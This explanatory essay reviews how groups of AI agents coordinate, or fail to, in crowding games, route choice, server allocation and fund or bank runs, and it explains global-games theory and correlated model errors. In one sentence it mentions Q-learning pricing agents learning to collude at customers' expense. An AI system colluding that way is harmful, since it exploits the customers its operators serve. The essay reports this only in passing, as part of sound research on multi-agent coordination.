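Arthur's simulated bar-goers therefore predicted attendance with a variety of simple rules, such as "the same number as last week" or "the opposite of last week". *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes how attendance hovers around the threshold on average but fluctuates a good deal. After a quiet week, more people's rules predict room at the bar, so attendance rises, and after a crowded week it falls.

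In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the puzzle into the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. The main lesson of later work, as Mori and Johnson (2026) summarize it in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, is that simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity as long as their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated. Agents that reason alike swing together between overcrowding the place and leaving it empty.

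Experiments on crowding among people have had mixed results. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues in which the number of people entering a market settled close to its capacity, even though individual choices were hard to predict. Mori and Johnson cite an experiment by Thorsten Chmura and Thomas Pitz in which people's choices oscillated and often went to extremes.

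### What a coin flip can achieve

The simplest way for agents to avoid reasoning alike is for each to choose at random, without trying to predict the crowd. If there are N agents and room for C of them, each can go with probability C/N, just as each van took the side road with a probability of 30%. At El Farol, with 100 people and room for 60, the probability is 60%, and attendance falls between 50 and 70 on about 97% of nights. As with the vans, the total is over the limit nearly half the time, but seldom by much. If all 100 people reasoned identically, either everyone would go or no one would.

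Self-interested agents may not want to follow this rule, though. In the game that Mori and Johnson used, an agent scores +1 if it goes and the total is within capacity, or if it stays home and the total is over capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. Take three agents with room for one. If each goes with probability 1/3, the chance that two or more go is:

1 − (2/3)³ − 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 7/27 ≈ 25.9%

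But an agent whose two rivals follow this rule does better by always going. Going wins if both rivals stay home (probability 4/9), while staying wins only if both go (probability 1/9). For no agent to gain by deviating, each must go half the time, which makes the overload rate 50%. With four agents and room for two, the C/N rule gives an overload rate of 31.25%. Self-interested agents who randomize would each go about 65% of the time, giving an overload rate of about 57%.

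In each case, the lower figure is what an operator could achieve by programming the agents to randomize, and the higher figure is what rational agents would produce if each maximized only its own score.

### Three or four LLM agents

Mori and Johnson ran this game 43 times with groups of three or four agents, for 30 to 100 rounds each. They told each LLM agent the number of players, the capacity, and its goal of maximizing its own score. The agents could not communicate, but each saw the attendance for the previous five to ten rounds. The agents therefore had more information than Stein's traders, who do not learn how many others were in the trade.

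The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In groups of four with room for two, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare both figures with the 31.25% that the C/N rule would give. (The 25.9% baseline applies to their groups of three with room for one.)

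By that standard, all the models did badly. But 57% is arguably the fairer comparison, since the agents were playing for their own scores. The smaller models were close to it, and only the larger ones crowded the resource more than self-interested agents choosing at random would. Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models are better at finding patterns in recent attendance, including patterns that are only noise. If the bar was empty twice in a row, every agent may conclude that it will be empty again and go.

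Instructions about personality affected overloading more than model size did. In groups of three with room for one, all using the larger models, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents who believed that trends continue, and 89% for optimists. But caution also left agents without a place for long stretches. Across all the runs, about a quarter of the agents rarely asked for a place, and their longest spell without getting one averaged 73.5 rounds.

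The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that larger models do worse. The 43 runs varied group size, capacity, model, personality and the method of adding randomness all at once, so the larger models may have done worse for a reason other than size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this and report no significance tests for the difference. The groups also had only three or four agents, and newer models have replaced all six tested.

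*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested seven agents built on very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, and found that the best approach depends on how scarce the resource is. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the fewest overloads occurred when each agent decided at random, with a probability of going equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When there was room for more than about half, groups of diverse agents that learned from experience did better and almost never overloaded the system. Some of that success came from leaving room unused, because in one version only three or four agents typically went even when more would have fit. The models did little reasoning. Each predicted the next number in a series of attendance figures, and a separate program turned the prediction into a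 probability of going.

### Fifty agents and two roads

In September, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari ran a larger and better-controlled test, reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Fifty agents running GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning mode off, chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave each driver a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw which road it had taken and its travel time for each of the last five days, and was instructed to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues varied what else the agents saw.

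| What the agents saw each morning | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| No report | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others would follow it | 95 |
| Coin flips instead of agents | 60.8 |

With no report, almost all the agents switched roads every morning, so the traffic jam moved back and forth between the two roads. With the tip and the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road while the other was nearly empty. They avoided the empty road because they expected everyone else to take it. A driver who switched alone would have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26, but few did. In the runs that Ezaki and colleagues extended, the jam was still there after 100 days.

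This result depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model got stuck on one road. Switching on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini cut the average trip under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even when it saw only the tip, and the average trip took 92 minutes. More reasoning therefore does not reliably prevent or cause crowding.

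People did much better. Groups of twenty averaged about 62 minutes, both with yesterday's travel times and with the tip and the warning. This matched what coin flips would give because some people regularly took the road that had been emptier, others regularly avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced out.

People could also take advantage of agents that all made the same choice. When five people shared the roads with fifteen GPT-5.4 mini agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

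### Contrary results

Some groups of LLM agents do spread out. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* describes a 2025 simulation in which 40 agents chose between two routes for 20 days. On the first day, they all took the route that was faster when empty. They then quickly settled into a split that made both routes take equally long, and stopped changing routes because they reasoned that switching would only slow down the other one. The paper presents this as a sign that LLM agents can reproduce a standard traffic equilibrium.

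Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found that the format of agents' memory can affect how much they crowd onto one route. They had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. When each agent received the full transcript of its earlier rounds, the emptier route carried only about 15% of the traffic on average. When each received a short summary instead, that route carried about 40%, close to the 41% expected if every agent had flipped a coin. Agents also switched routes less when they saw only their own past choices instead of everyone's.

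Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, reported a similar pattern in November. Ten agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played El Farol and five other games. All saw an anonymous summary of the previous round, and some could also see what particular agents had done. In El Farol, the group tended to do worse when agents could see more of each other's past choices.

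Agents that can talk to each other may do somewhat better. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. Nearby agents could exchange messages. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make room for others. But the researchers gave the agents no goal, so the mild crowding may reflect a preference for company more than a failure to coordinate.

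### Randomness as a remedy

Although coin flips work well, LLM agents often don't randomize their choices. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that agents guided only by a prompt have trouble reaching stable outcomes in games whose equilibrium requires random choices. An agent that looks for the best option tends to pick the same one every time, and its copies tend to pick it too.

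Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this in October with much newer models. Nine agents each had one round to finish their last job. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record showing this. The agents would have completed eight jobs if seven had chosen A and two had chosen B, and 7.40 on average if each had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%.

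GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. An agent at A had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job and would have been certain to finish it by moving to B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.88. Self-interest can't explain these results, because agents that knew the capacities and randomized purely for their own benefit would have chosen A 81% of the time and completed 7.29 jobs. The agents did not know how many jobs were left, but telling Luna and Haiku that there were nine did not solve the problem.

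Ezaki and colleagues then added a private random number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. In a further test, giving all nine agents the same number did not help Sol, which completed 5.12 jobs, but giving them different numbers raised the figure to 7.25. The overall share of jobs sent to A was almost the same in both cases, but with different numbers the agents within a group no longer tended to make the same choice.

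Private numbers did not work for every model. Haiku and Luna still chose A almost every time, and Opus refused to answer in a third of cases. Haiku agents split between the servers only when they had an explicit rule, such as going to B if their number was below 0.22 (roughly two agents in nine) and to A otherwise. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 of the eight jobs. The remaining shortfall is due to chance, because the number of agents that draw a low number varies. To complete all eight jobs every time, someone has to assign the agents to servers.

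Another option is to give agents different information. On the two roads, groups of twenty averaged 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's travel times and 95 when everyone saw the tip and the warning. When five agents saw the warning and the other fifteen saw the travel times, the average fell to 65, because the two groups' biases partly canceled out.

Randomizing is harder in a financial market, because the right probability depends on how many traders are considering the same trade. In the example of the asset worth 100, suppose 100 traders are watching and each buys with a probability of 10%. About ten will buy, give or take three, and the final price will usually be within a few points of value. But if 200 traders are watching and each still believes there are 100, about twenty will buy and the price will overshoot to 110. The operator of a server or a road can count its users and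 set the probability accordingly, but Stein's traders don't know how many others are watching. An order with a price limit therefore protects them better, provided they have some estimate of value to base the limit on.

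## Global games: runs on an institution that could have survived

Redemptions from a fund are strategic complements, unlike purchases in a crowded trade, because the fund has to sell assets to pay investors who leave, and less remains for those who stay. A run can therefore bring down a fund that would have survived if its investors had stayed. The theory of global games predicts when this will happen.

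### Two equilibria when everyone knows the fund's strength

Let θ be a fund's strength, the share of investors who must redeem to make it fail. If θ is 0.3, the fund fails when at least 30% redeem. Suppose an investor who redeems gets 40 cents on the dollar whatever happens, while one who stays gets the full dollar if the fund survives and nothing if it fails. Compared with staying, redeeming gains 40 cents if the fund fails and loses 60 cents if it survives. More generally, call the loss t and the gain 1 − t, so t is 0.6 here.

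When everyone knows θ exactly, everyone should redeem if θ is below 0, because the fund fails even if nobody leaves. Everyone should stay if θ is above 1, because the fund survives even if everybody leaves. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. If all the others stay, the fund survives and staying is best, and if all the others redeem, it fails and redeeming is best. The game doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, even for a fund that could pay out 90% of its investors.

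### How private errors leave a single threshold

Now suppose each investor sees θ with a private error of up to 0.05 in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely. Suppose also that investors redeem if their signal is below some cutoff and stay if it is above.

An investor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff knows that the others will redeem if their signals are lower than its own. It doesn't know whether its error is high or low compared with theirs, so it sees itself as equally likely to rank anywhere among them. From its point of view, the share of investors who redeem is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

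Let θ* be the strength at which the fund only just fails. At that strength, a share θ* of the investors have signals below the cutoff. Weaker funds have more redemptions and fail, and stronger funds have fewer and survive. So the investor at the cutoff expects the fund to fail if the share redeeming is above θ*, which has a probability of 1 − θ*. This investor must also be indifferent between redeeming and staying, which means that the expected gain from redeeming equals the expected loss:

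(1 − θ*) × (1 − t) = θ* × t

This simplifies to θ* = 1 − t. With t = 0.6, every fund with a strength below 0.4 fails. The size of the errors does not affect θ*, but it slightly affects the cutoff for signals, which is 0.39 when errors can be as large as 0.05.

| Strength of the fund | Share who redeem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | fails |
| 0.36 | 80% | fails |
| 0.40 | 40% | only just fails |
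| 0.42 | 20% | survives |
| 0.45 | 0% | survives |

All five funds would have survived if everyone had stayed. In the fund with a strength of 0.3, no signal is higher than 0.35, so everyone redeems and gets 40 cents instead of a dollar. Each of these investors knows for certain that the fund would survive if nobody left but, like the delivery vans, knows too little about the others.

They can't all stay, as they could when θ was common knowledge, because private errors connect this fund to funds that are beyond saving. An investor with a signal below −0.01 thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the fund will fail even if nobody leaves, and so redeems whatever the others do. Investors with slightly higher signals have to allow for those redemptions, which makes redeeming the best choice for any signal below 0.026. Allowing for these redemptions in turn raises the figure to 0.059, and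 so on. The same reasoning works downward from funds that can't fail. Investors with signals above 0.99 always stay, then those above 0.935, then those above 0.886. Each step closes one-eleventh of the remaining distance to 0.39 from either side, so 0.39 is the only cutoff left.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced this argument in 1993 with a game in which two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays nothing. Both gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but when each sees θ with a private error, they invest only if their signals are above 1/2. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the theory to currency attacks in 1998.

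Few investors would work through dozens of steps like these. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that investors can reach the same choice by assuming that every possible share of redemptions is equally likely and doing whatever pays best on that assumption. For a fund with a strength of 0.3, this gives a 70% chance of failure. Redeeming then gains 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents on average, so the investor redeems. At a strength of 0.5, redeeming loses 10 cents on average, so the investor stays.

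The threshold also shows that paying more to investors who redeem can leave investors with less on average. Morris and Shin make this point about lenders with collateral, and it carries over to the fund. A higher payout reduces losses when the fund fails, but it also makes redeeming more tempting, so more funds fail. If errors are tiny and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, investors get 84 cents on average when the payout is 20 cents, but only 76 when it is 40.

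Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that letting depositors withdraw on demand exposes a bank to panics, but their model did not determine how likely a panic was. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) made the outcome depend on the economic fundamentals, which let them calculate that probability and relate it to the terms of the deposit. Banks are harder to analyze than the fund example because withdrawals are not always strategic complements. Once a bank is sure to run out of money, a longer line makes joining it less worthwhile. Goldstein and Pauzner still proved that there is a single threshold, but they had to assume that errors are spread evenly, as in the fund example.

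The single threshold also requires private signals to be precise enough relative to public information, which can bring back both equilibria if it is too precise.

### People in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which people played a game modeled on a currency attack. In some sessions all players knew the true state, and in others each had a private signal. In theory, common knowledge allows two equilibria and private signals allow only one. Yet players settled on thresholds in both kinds of session, and their behavior was about equally predictable.

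With private signals, the thresholds were close to those the theory predicts. With common knowledge, they moved toward the equilibrium that paid the players most, which in a currency attack means attacking together more often. Changing the payoffs shifted behavior in the predicted direction. So people seem to find a shared rule even when the game doesn't supply one. Software may not do the same. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) points out that the theory of global games doesn't establish that LLM agents form beliefs in the way it describes.

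### Thirty AI investors in a mutual fund

The mutual fund experiment described earlier tests this directly. *Ex Machina*, the working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues behind the May bulletin, gives the full design and identifies the language model as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which dates from May 2025.

The fund has 50 investors. Thirty are AI agents that choose whether to redeem, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that amount, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If W agents redeem, each investor who stays gets:

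2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

In this game θ measures the strength of economic fundamentals, so its thresholds can't be compared with the 0.4 above. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 agents do, and 0.79 if 29 do. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. When it is above about 0.77, staying is best even if all the other agents redeem. If everyone knows θ, there are two equilibria between these values. With private signals, the paper's formula gives a single threshold of about 0.57.

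Anand and colleagues tested 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1. They trained the Q-learning agents 25 times, for 500,000 episodes each. Each LLM agent was a separate call to the model, with the randomness setting at zero, and made a single decision. The researchers repeated the LLM runs three times.

When θ was known and the fund's return was certain, both kinds of agent made the right choice at very low and very high θ. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, where staying becomes the better choice for an agent who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay.

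The LLM agents split between staying and redeeming. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the agents' written reasoning by what each agent expected the others to do. At θ = 0.55, agents that expected the others to stay also stayed. Those that expected the others to play safe redeemed, as did those that treated every outcome as equally likely or prepared for the worst. Each line of reasoning was sound, and tiny numerical differences between calls with the same prompt could switch an agent from one to another. Written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reaches its decision, but here it fits what the agents did.

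The prompt's framing also had a small effect. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money, more agents expected the others to cooperate and fewer redeemed. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. Describing the fund in plain words, without formulas, led to about the same redemptions as the original prompt.

### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund now earned a return of 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, so the average return was the same as before. This made almost no difference to the LLM agents, which compared expected payoffs accurately. At θ = 0.6, for instance, they correctly calculated that staying and redeeming pay the same when 20 others redeem.

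Default risk made the Q-learning agents run on sound funds, through the hot stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March named the effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In the experiment, at θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.60 on average if everyone stays, while redeeming pays 1.00. The agents' learning rate is 0.1, so each default cuts an agent's estimate for staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row would lower it from 1.60 to 0.94, and the agent would start to redeem.

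If each of the 25 values of θ comes up equally often, an agent meets this one 20,000 times during training, so it will almost certainly see five defaults in a row at some point, even though the chance on any one occasion is about 1 in 3,000. Agents experiment constantly at first but less than 1% of the time by the end, so they may never correct for a late run of bad luck. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff for those still in the fund.

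In other research, Q-learning agents that set prices have learned to collude and earned more at their customers' expense. Here, the Q-learning agents settled on the outcome with the lowest payoff for themselves. In one set of runs, they redeemed even when θ was as high as about 0.85, well into the range where staying is best whatever the others do.

Several follow-up tests support this explanation. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Lower learning rates delayed the run, and at θ = 0.8 the slowest learners were still staying in the fund when training ended. When the fund could also run out of cash, so that some redeemers got nothing, the agents redeemed even more, until θ reached about 0.95. An agent is certain to lose everything if it stays in a fund with no cash, but it might be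 paid if it redeems.

The result depends heavily on agents that gradually stop experimenting. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agents that kept trying both actions would estimate the payoffs more accurately, but they consider this unrealistic because experimenting costs money. It does in live trading, but much less so when training in a simulator or on past data. An agent that averaged its whole history of defaults and good years would also learn that staying had paid better. The experiment shows a weakness in a simple learning rule, but it doesn't show that every trading system that learns from rewards will share it.

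### Private signals bring the LLM agents together

In the final version, each agent saw only a private signal of θ, with an error of up to 0.01 or up to 0.05, and the prompt explained how the signals worked. The split among the LLM agents disappeared. At θ = 0.55 with the larger errors, all 30 expected the others to redeem if their signals fell below a threshold, and followed such a rule themselves. Sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed, because their signals differed.

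Private signals improved coordination here because they gave the agents a reason to prefer one way of predicting what the others would do. In the parimutuel pool, such signals left the price wrong.

Better coordination still did not produce the best outcome. Everyone does better if all agents stay whenever θ is above 0.5, but agents that follow the theory run on funds with θ up to about 0.57. The LLM agents may have been slightly more willing to stay. With a threshold of 0.57, between 21 and 22 of the 30 should redeem on average at θ = 0.55, and 16 did, though this is a single round.

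The Q-learning agents gained less from private signals. Without default risk, they stayed close to the theory when signal errors were small but redeemed too often when the errors were larger. Agents with low signals redeemed, which reduced the payoff for those with high signals, who then learned to redeem as well.

The LLM agents may also have succeeded because they recognized the problem. The prompt gave the range of θ, the distribution of the errors and the fact that they were independent, just as a textbook on global games would. Some of the agents named the theory in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues argue that the earlier split shows the model was not reciting a known answer. This argument is convincing for that version of the game but less so for this one, which has a single published solution. The researchers expect agents to disagree more if they aren't told how the signals work,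 but they did not test this. Real investors have research reports and market rumors of unknown quality, so the untested case is closer to practice.

Every group also consisted of copies of one kind of agent. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik named mixed groups and redemption fees as subjects for future work. A few Q-learning agents that redeem too readily could give LLM agents in the same fund a good reason to leave.

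### Newer models in a repeated bank run

R1-0528 agents ran on a fund only when it was weak or in the uncertain middle range. Newer models have done much worse in a different game. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in September on a bank with 15 depositors, all running the same model. The game lasted up to 12 rounds, and every depositor saw the bank's accounts from the previous round. No depositor had a private signal about them. A depositor got 1 for withdrawing, or 1.114 for staying to the end if the bank survived.

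The bank failed in 77% of the runs, though it would have survived every time if the depositors had stayed. It failed in all five runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-flash, in four with Qwen3.8-flash and in three with MiniMax-M3. It survived all five runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

These runs may have been rational. According to its balance sheet, the bank could pay out about eight of the 15 deposits and remain solvent, but a ninth withdrawal would break it, and the remaining depositors would get back roughly 0.8 each. Under the simple rule from Morris and Shin, a depositor treats every number of withdrawals by the others as equally likely. Staying is then worth slightly less than 1, so the depositor should leave. This calculation ignores the later rounds and a limit on withdrawals per round, but it suggests that the reward for staying was too small to outweigh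 even a moderate fear of a run.

The way the agents entered their decisions may also have contributed. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used it to draw the agent's action at random every round. An agent that gave 8% each time, out of caution, would have a 63% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If all 15 did so, more than nine would leave on average, enough to make the bank fail even if no agent thought a run was likely. Fu and colleagues list a version with direct choices as a future check. Such caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average probability of withdrawing rose toward 53% as the runs went on.

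Fu and colleagues also let depositors commit to staying. The failure rate fell to 46% when the bank paid depositors to commit, to 29% when it asked for commitments without paying, and to 26% when depositors formed their own coalition. Payment probably worked less well because the promised money weakened the bank by adding to its debts. Commitments had to come early to help much, and they didn't help every model. With the coalition option, the bank still failed in four of five runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and in all five with GPT-5.6 Terra.

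### Would AI make crises faster and sharper?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a global game to argue that AI will make crises quicker and more severe. In their model, staying costs c and, if there is no crisis, earns b, while running pays 0. This is equivalent to the fund game, and with c = 0.4 and b = 1 the threshold c/b is again 0.4. They change the game in three ways to represent AI, and each change supports a different part of their conclusion.

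The first is better information. If AI gives investors more precise private signals, the threshold stays where it is, so crises don't become more frequent, but the change from calm to crisis becomes more abrupt. In the fund example, with signal errors of up to 0.05, redemptions rise from none to everyone as the fund's strength falls from 0.44 to 0.34. With errors a tenth as large, the same change happens between 0.404 and 0.394. Fewer investors needlessly leave funds that survive, and nearly everyone leaves funds that fail. This is good support for the claim that AI makes crises sharper, and it requires only that AI reads the evidence more accurately.

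The second change concerns shared information. Because AI systems often learn from the same data and have similar designs, Danielsson and Uthemann assume, but do not derive, that AI makes public information more precise relative to private information. If this effect is large enough, both equilibria return and agents can run together only because they expect a run. The first change works against this effect by making private signals more precise. Which effect is larger depends on how firms use AI, and the experiments don't settle the question. With identical information, the R1-0528 agents split instead of running together, while most of the newer models in the bank game ran.

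Speed is the third change. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that people who try to run succeed with probability p, and that AI agents always succeed. If AI agents make up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and people have a 50% chance of getting out in time. With only human investors, institutions with strength below 0.2 fail. If half the investors are AI agents, the threshold rises to 0.3, and if all of them are, it rises to 0.4. More institutions fail because slow withdrawals had been protecting them.

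This supports the claim that AI would make crises more common, but only as far as people are slow to begin with. If p is already close to 1, AI can change little. Fu and colleagues point out that in March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, so human depositors can already run very quickly. The assumption that AI agents always get out is also doubtful when many of them are trying to sell to the same few buyers, because they can't all be first.

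The formula doesn't show that crises would unfold faster, because everyone in the model moves once, at the same time. Speed appears only as a better chance of getting out. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that a crisis could take minutes instead of days is reasonable, but it rests on how quickly software can trade and on past events such as the flash crash of 2010.

The single threshold might disappear when players can act more than once. In *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan let players act in many periods and learn as they go. They found that several equilibria can exist under the same information assumptions that guarantee only one when everybody moves once. Faster agents would have more opportunities to run in a given week, which might make the timing of a crisis harder to predict even if its likelihood stayed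 the same.

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that trading halts would stop AI systems that can anticipate them. They propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically in a crisis. The fund example shows why this could work. If a loan lets a fund pay out another 10% of its investors, it raises the fund's strength from 0.35 to 0.45, which is above the threshold. Nobody runs, so the central bank may never have to lend. But investors have to know about the commitment before they decide whether to withdraw.

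The argument treats AI agents as rational investors with better information and faster execution. The Q-learning agents that started runs on sound funds don't fit this description. Neither precise signals nor quick trades caused their run, and an announced loan might not have stopped it, because they respond only to payoffs they have experienced. They did redeem less when the loss from the fund's default was smaller.

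## When the agents share a model: correlated errors

In the drug forecast, a hundred agents each studied a different piece of evidence, and the calculation assumed that their errors were independent. Agents that run on the same language model can make correlated errors even if no two of them read the same document. Suppose the model tends to treat "no worse than the existing drug" as a failure, although the regulator often approves drugs on that basis. Every agent whose document contains such a result will lean toward rejection, repeating the same mistake.

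Agents can share errors for other reasons too. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same outdated belief. A shared prompt can make every agent too cautious, and a wrong figure from a data vendor will mislead every agent that uses its feed. In a December 2025 report for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues use the term "model uniformity" for financial firms' reliance on the same few base models.

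### How many independent agents a crowd is worth

Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair of agents has the same correlation, the average of N agents' estimates has an error variance of:

(σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For n independent agents, the variance would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent signals:

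n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A thousand agents whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five, independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | Upper limit |
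|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the drug forecast's sixty positive signals out of a hundred provide about as much evidence as three out of five, a margin of one signal. The probability of approval is then about 39% instead of 99.9%, so the exchange's price of 32% is only slightly too low.

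### Total demand

Correlation also affects how many agents turn up for the same trade. Here ρ measures the correlation between the agents' choices. If each of N agents buys with probability p, the average number of buyers is Np, and the variance is:

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for an average of yes-or-no votes. Each agent contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p).

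In the earlier example, an asset worth 100 trades at 90 and rises by 1 point per buyer. Suppose each of 100 traders buys with a probability of 10%. If they choose independently, the number of buyers has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of three. If their choices have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance rises to 9 × 20.8 = 187 and the standard deviation to about fourteen. On most days fewer than ten traders will buy and the price will stay too low, but occasionally thirty or more will buy and push it to 120 or more. If all 100 traders copy each other, there is a 90% chance that nobody buys and a 10% chance that they all buy and push the price to 190.

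The average number of buyers is ten in every case. A firm that tested one agent alone would see it buy 10% of the time and find nothing wrong.

Negative correlation reduces the variance. At the lowest possible correlation, ρ = −1/(N − 1), the variance is zero and exactly the right number of agents turn up. A dispatcher achieves this by assigning agents to servers, but coin flips can only reduce the correlation to zero.

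### From cautious prices to overconfident ones

In the large parimutuel pool, independent signals that are each right 75% of the time leave the winning outcome with only 75% of the money. If every bettor instead copies one such signal, they all think the same outcome has a 75% chance and put their whole stake on it. Its market probability is then 1.00, although it wins only 75% of the time.

A thousand copies of one model act like a single bettor, so the bias reverses, as it did in the smallest pools. The table shows the results when the bettors are split equally among several models, each with its own independent signal that is right 75% of the time.

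| Models in the pool | How they split | Market probability of the favorite | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The price is too extreme when all the models agree and too moderate when they split 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Three models disagree 56% of the time, so even a few truly independent models are enough to make the price too moderate more often than too extreme.

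The overconfident price also depends on the bettors not knowing they are copies. If they knew, a bet on the less likely outcome would look attractive, because it would win a quarter of the time and collect nearly the whole pool. In equilibrium they would put 75% of the money on the more likely outcome and 25% on the other, matching the true probabilities.

Copying also doesn't distort a price that averages the agents' probabilities. If all hundred agents in the drug forecast copied one positive signal, each would submit 39%, and 39% is the correct price given that signal. But someone may read the price as evidence of a hundred separate positive signals and conclude that approval is certain.

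### Copies of one model

Repeated answers from one model add little information. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. Doubling the number of ratings to twenty made almost no difference.

Begin, Gho and colleagues reported a similar result for trading in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (June 2026). Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%), and accuracy stayed flat as the number of agents rose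 from 5 to 40.

On many questions, the agents were either all correct or all wrong. They typically stated 90% to 100% confidence, far above their accuracy. Both patterns fit the overconfident pool more closely than the cautious one. However, the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the correlation.

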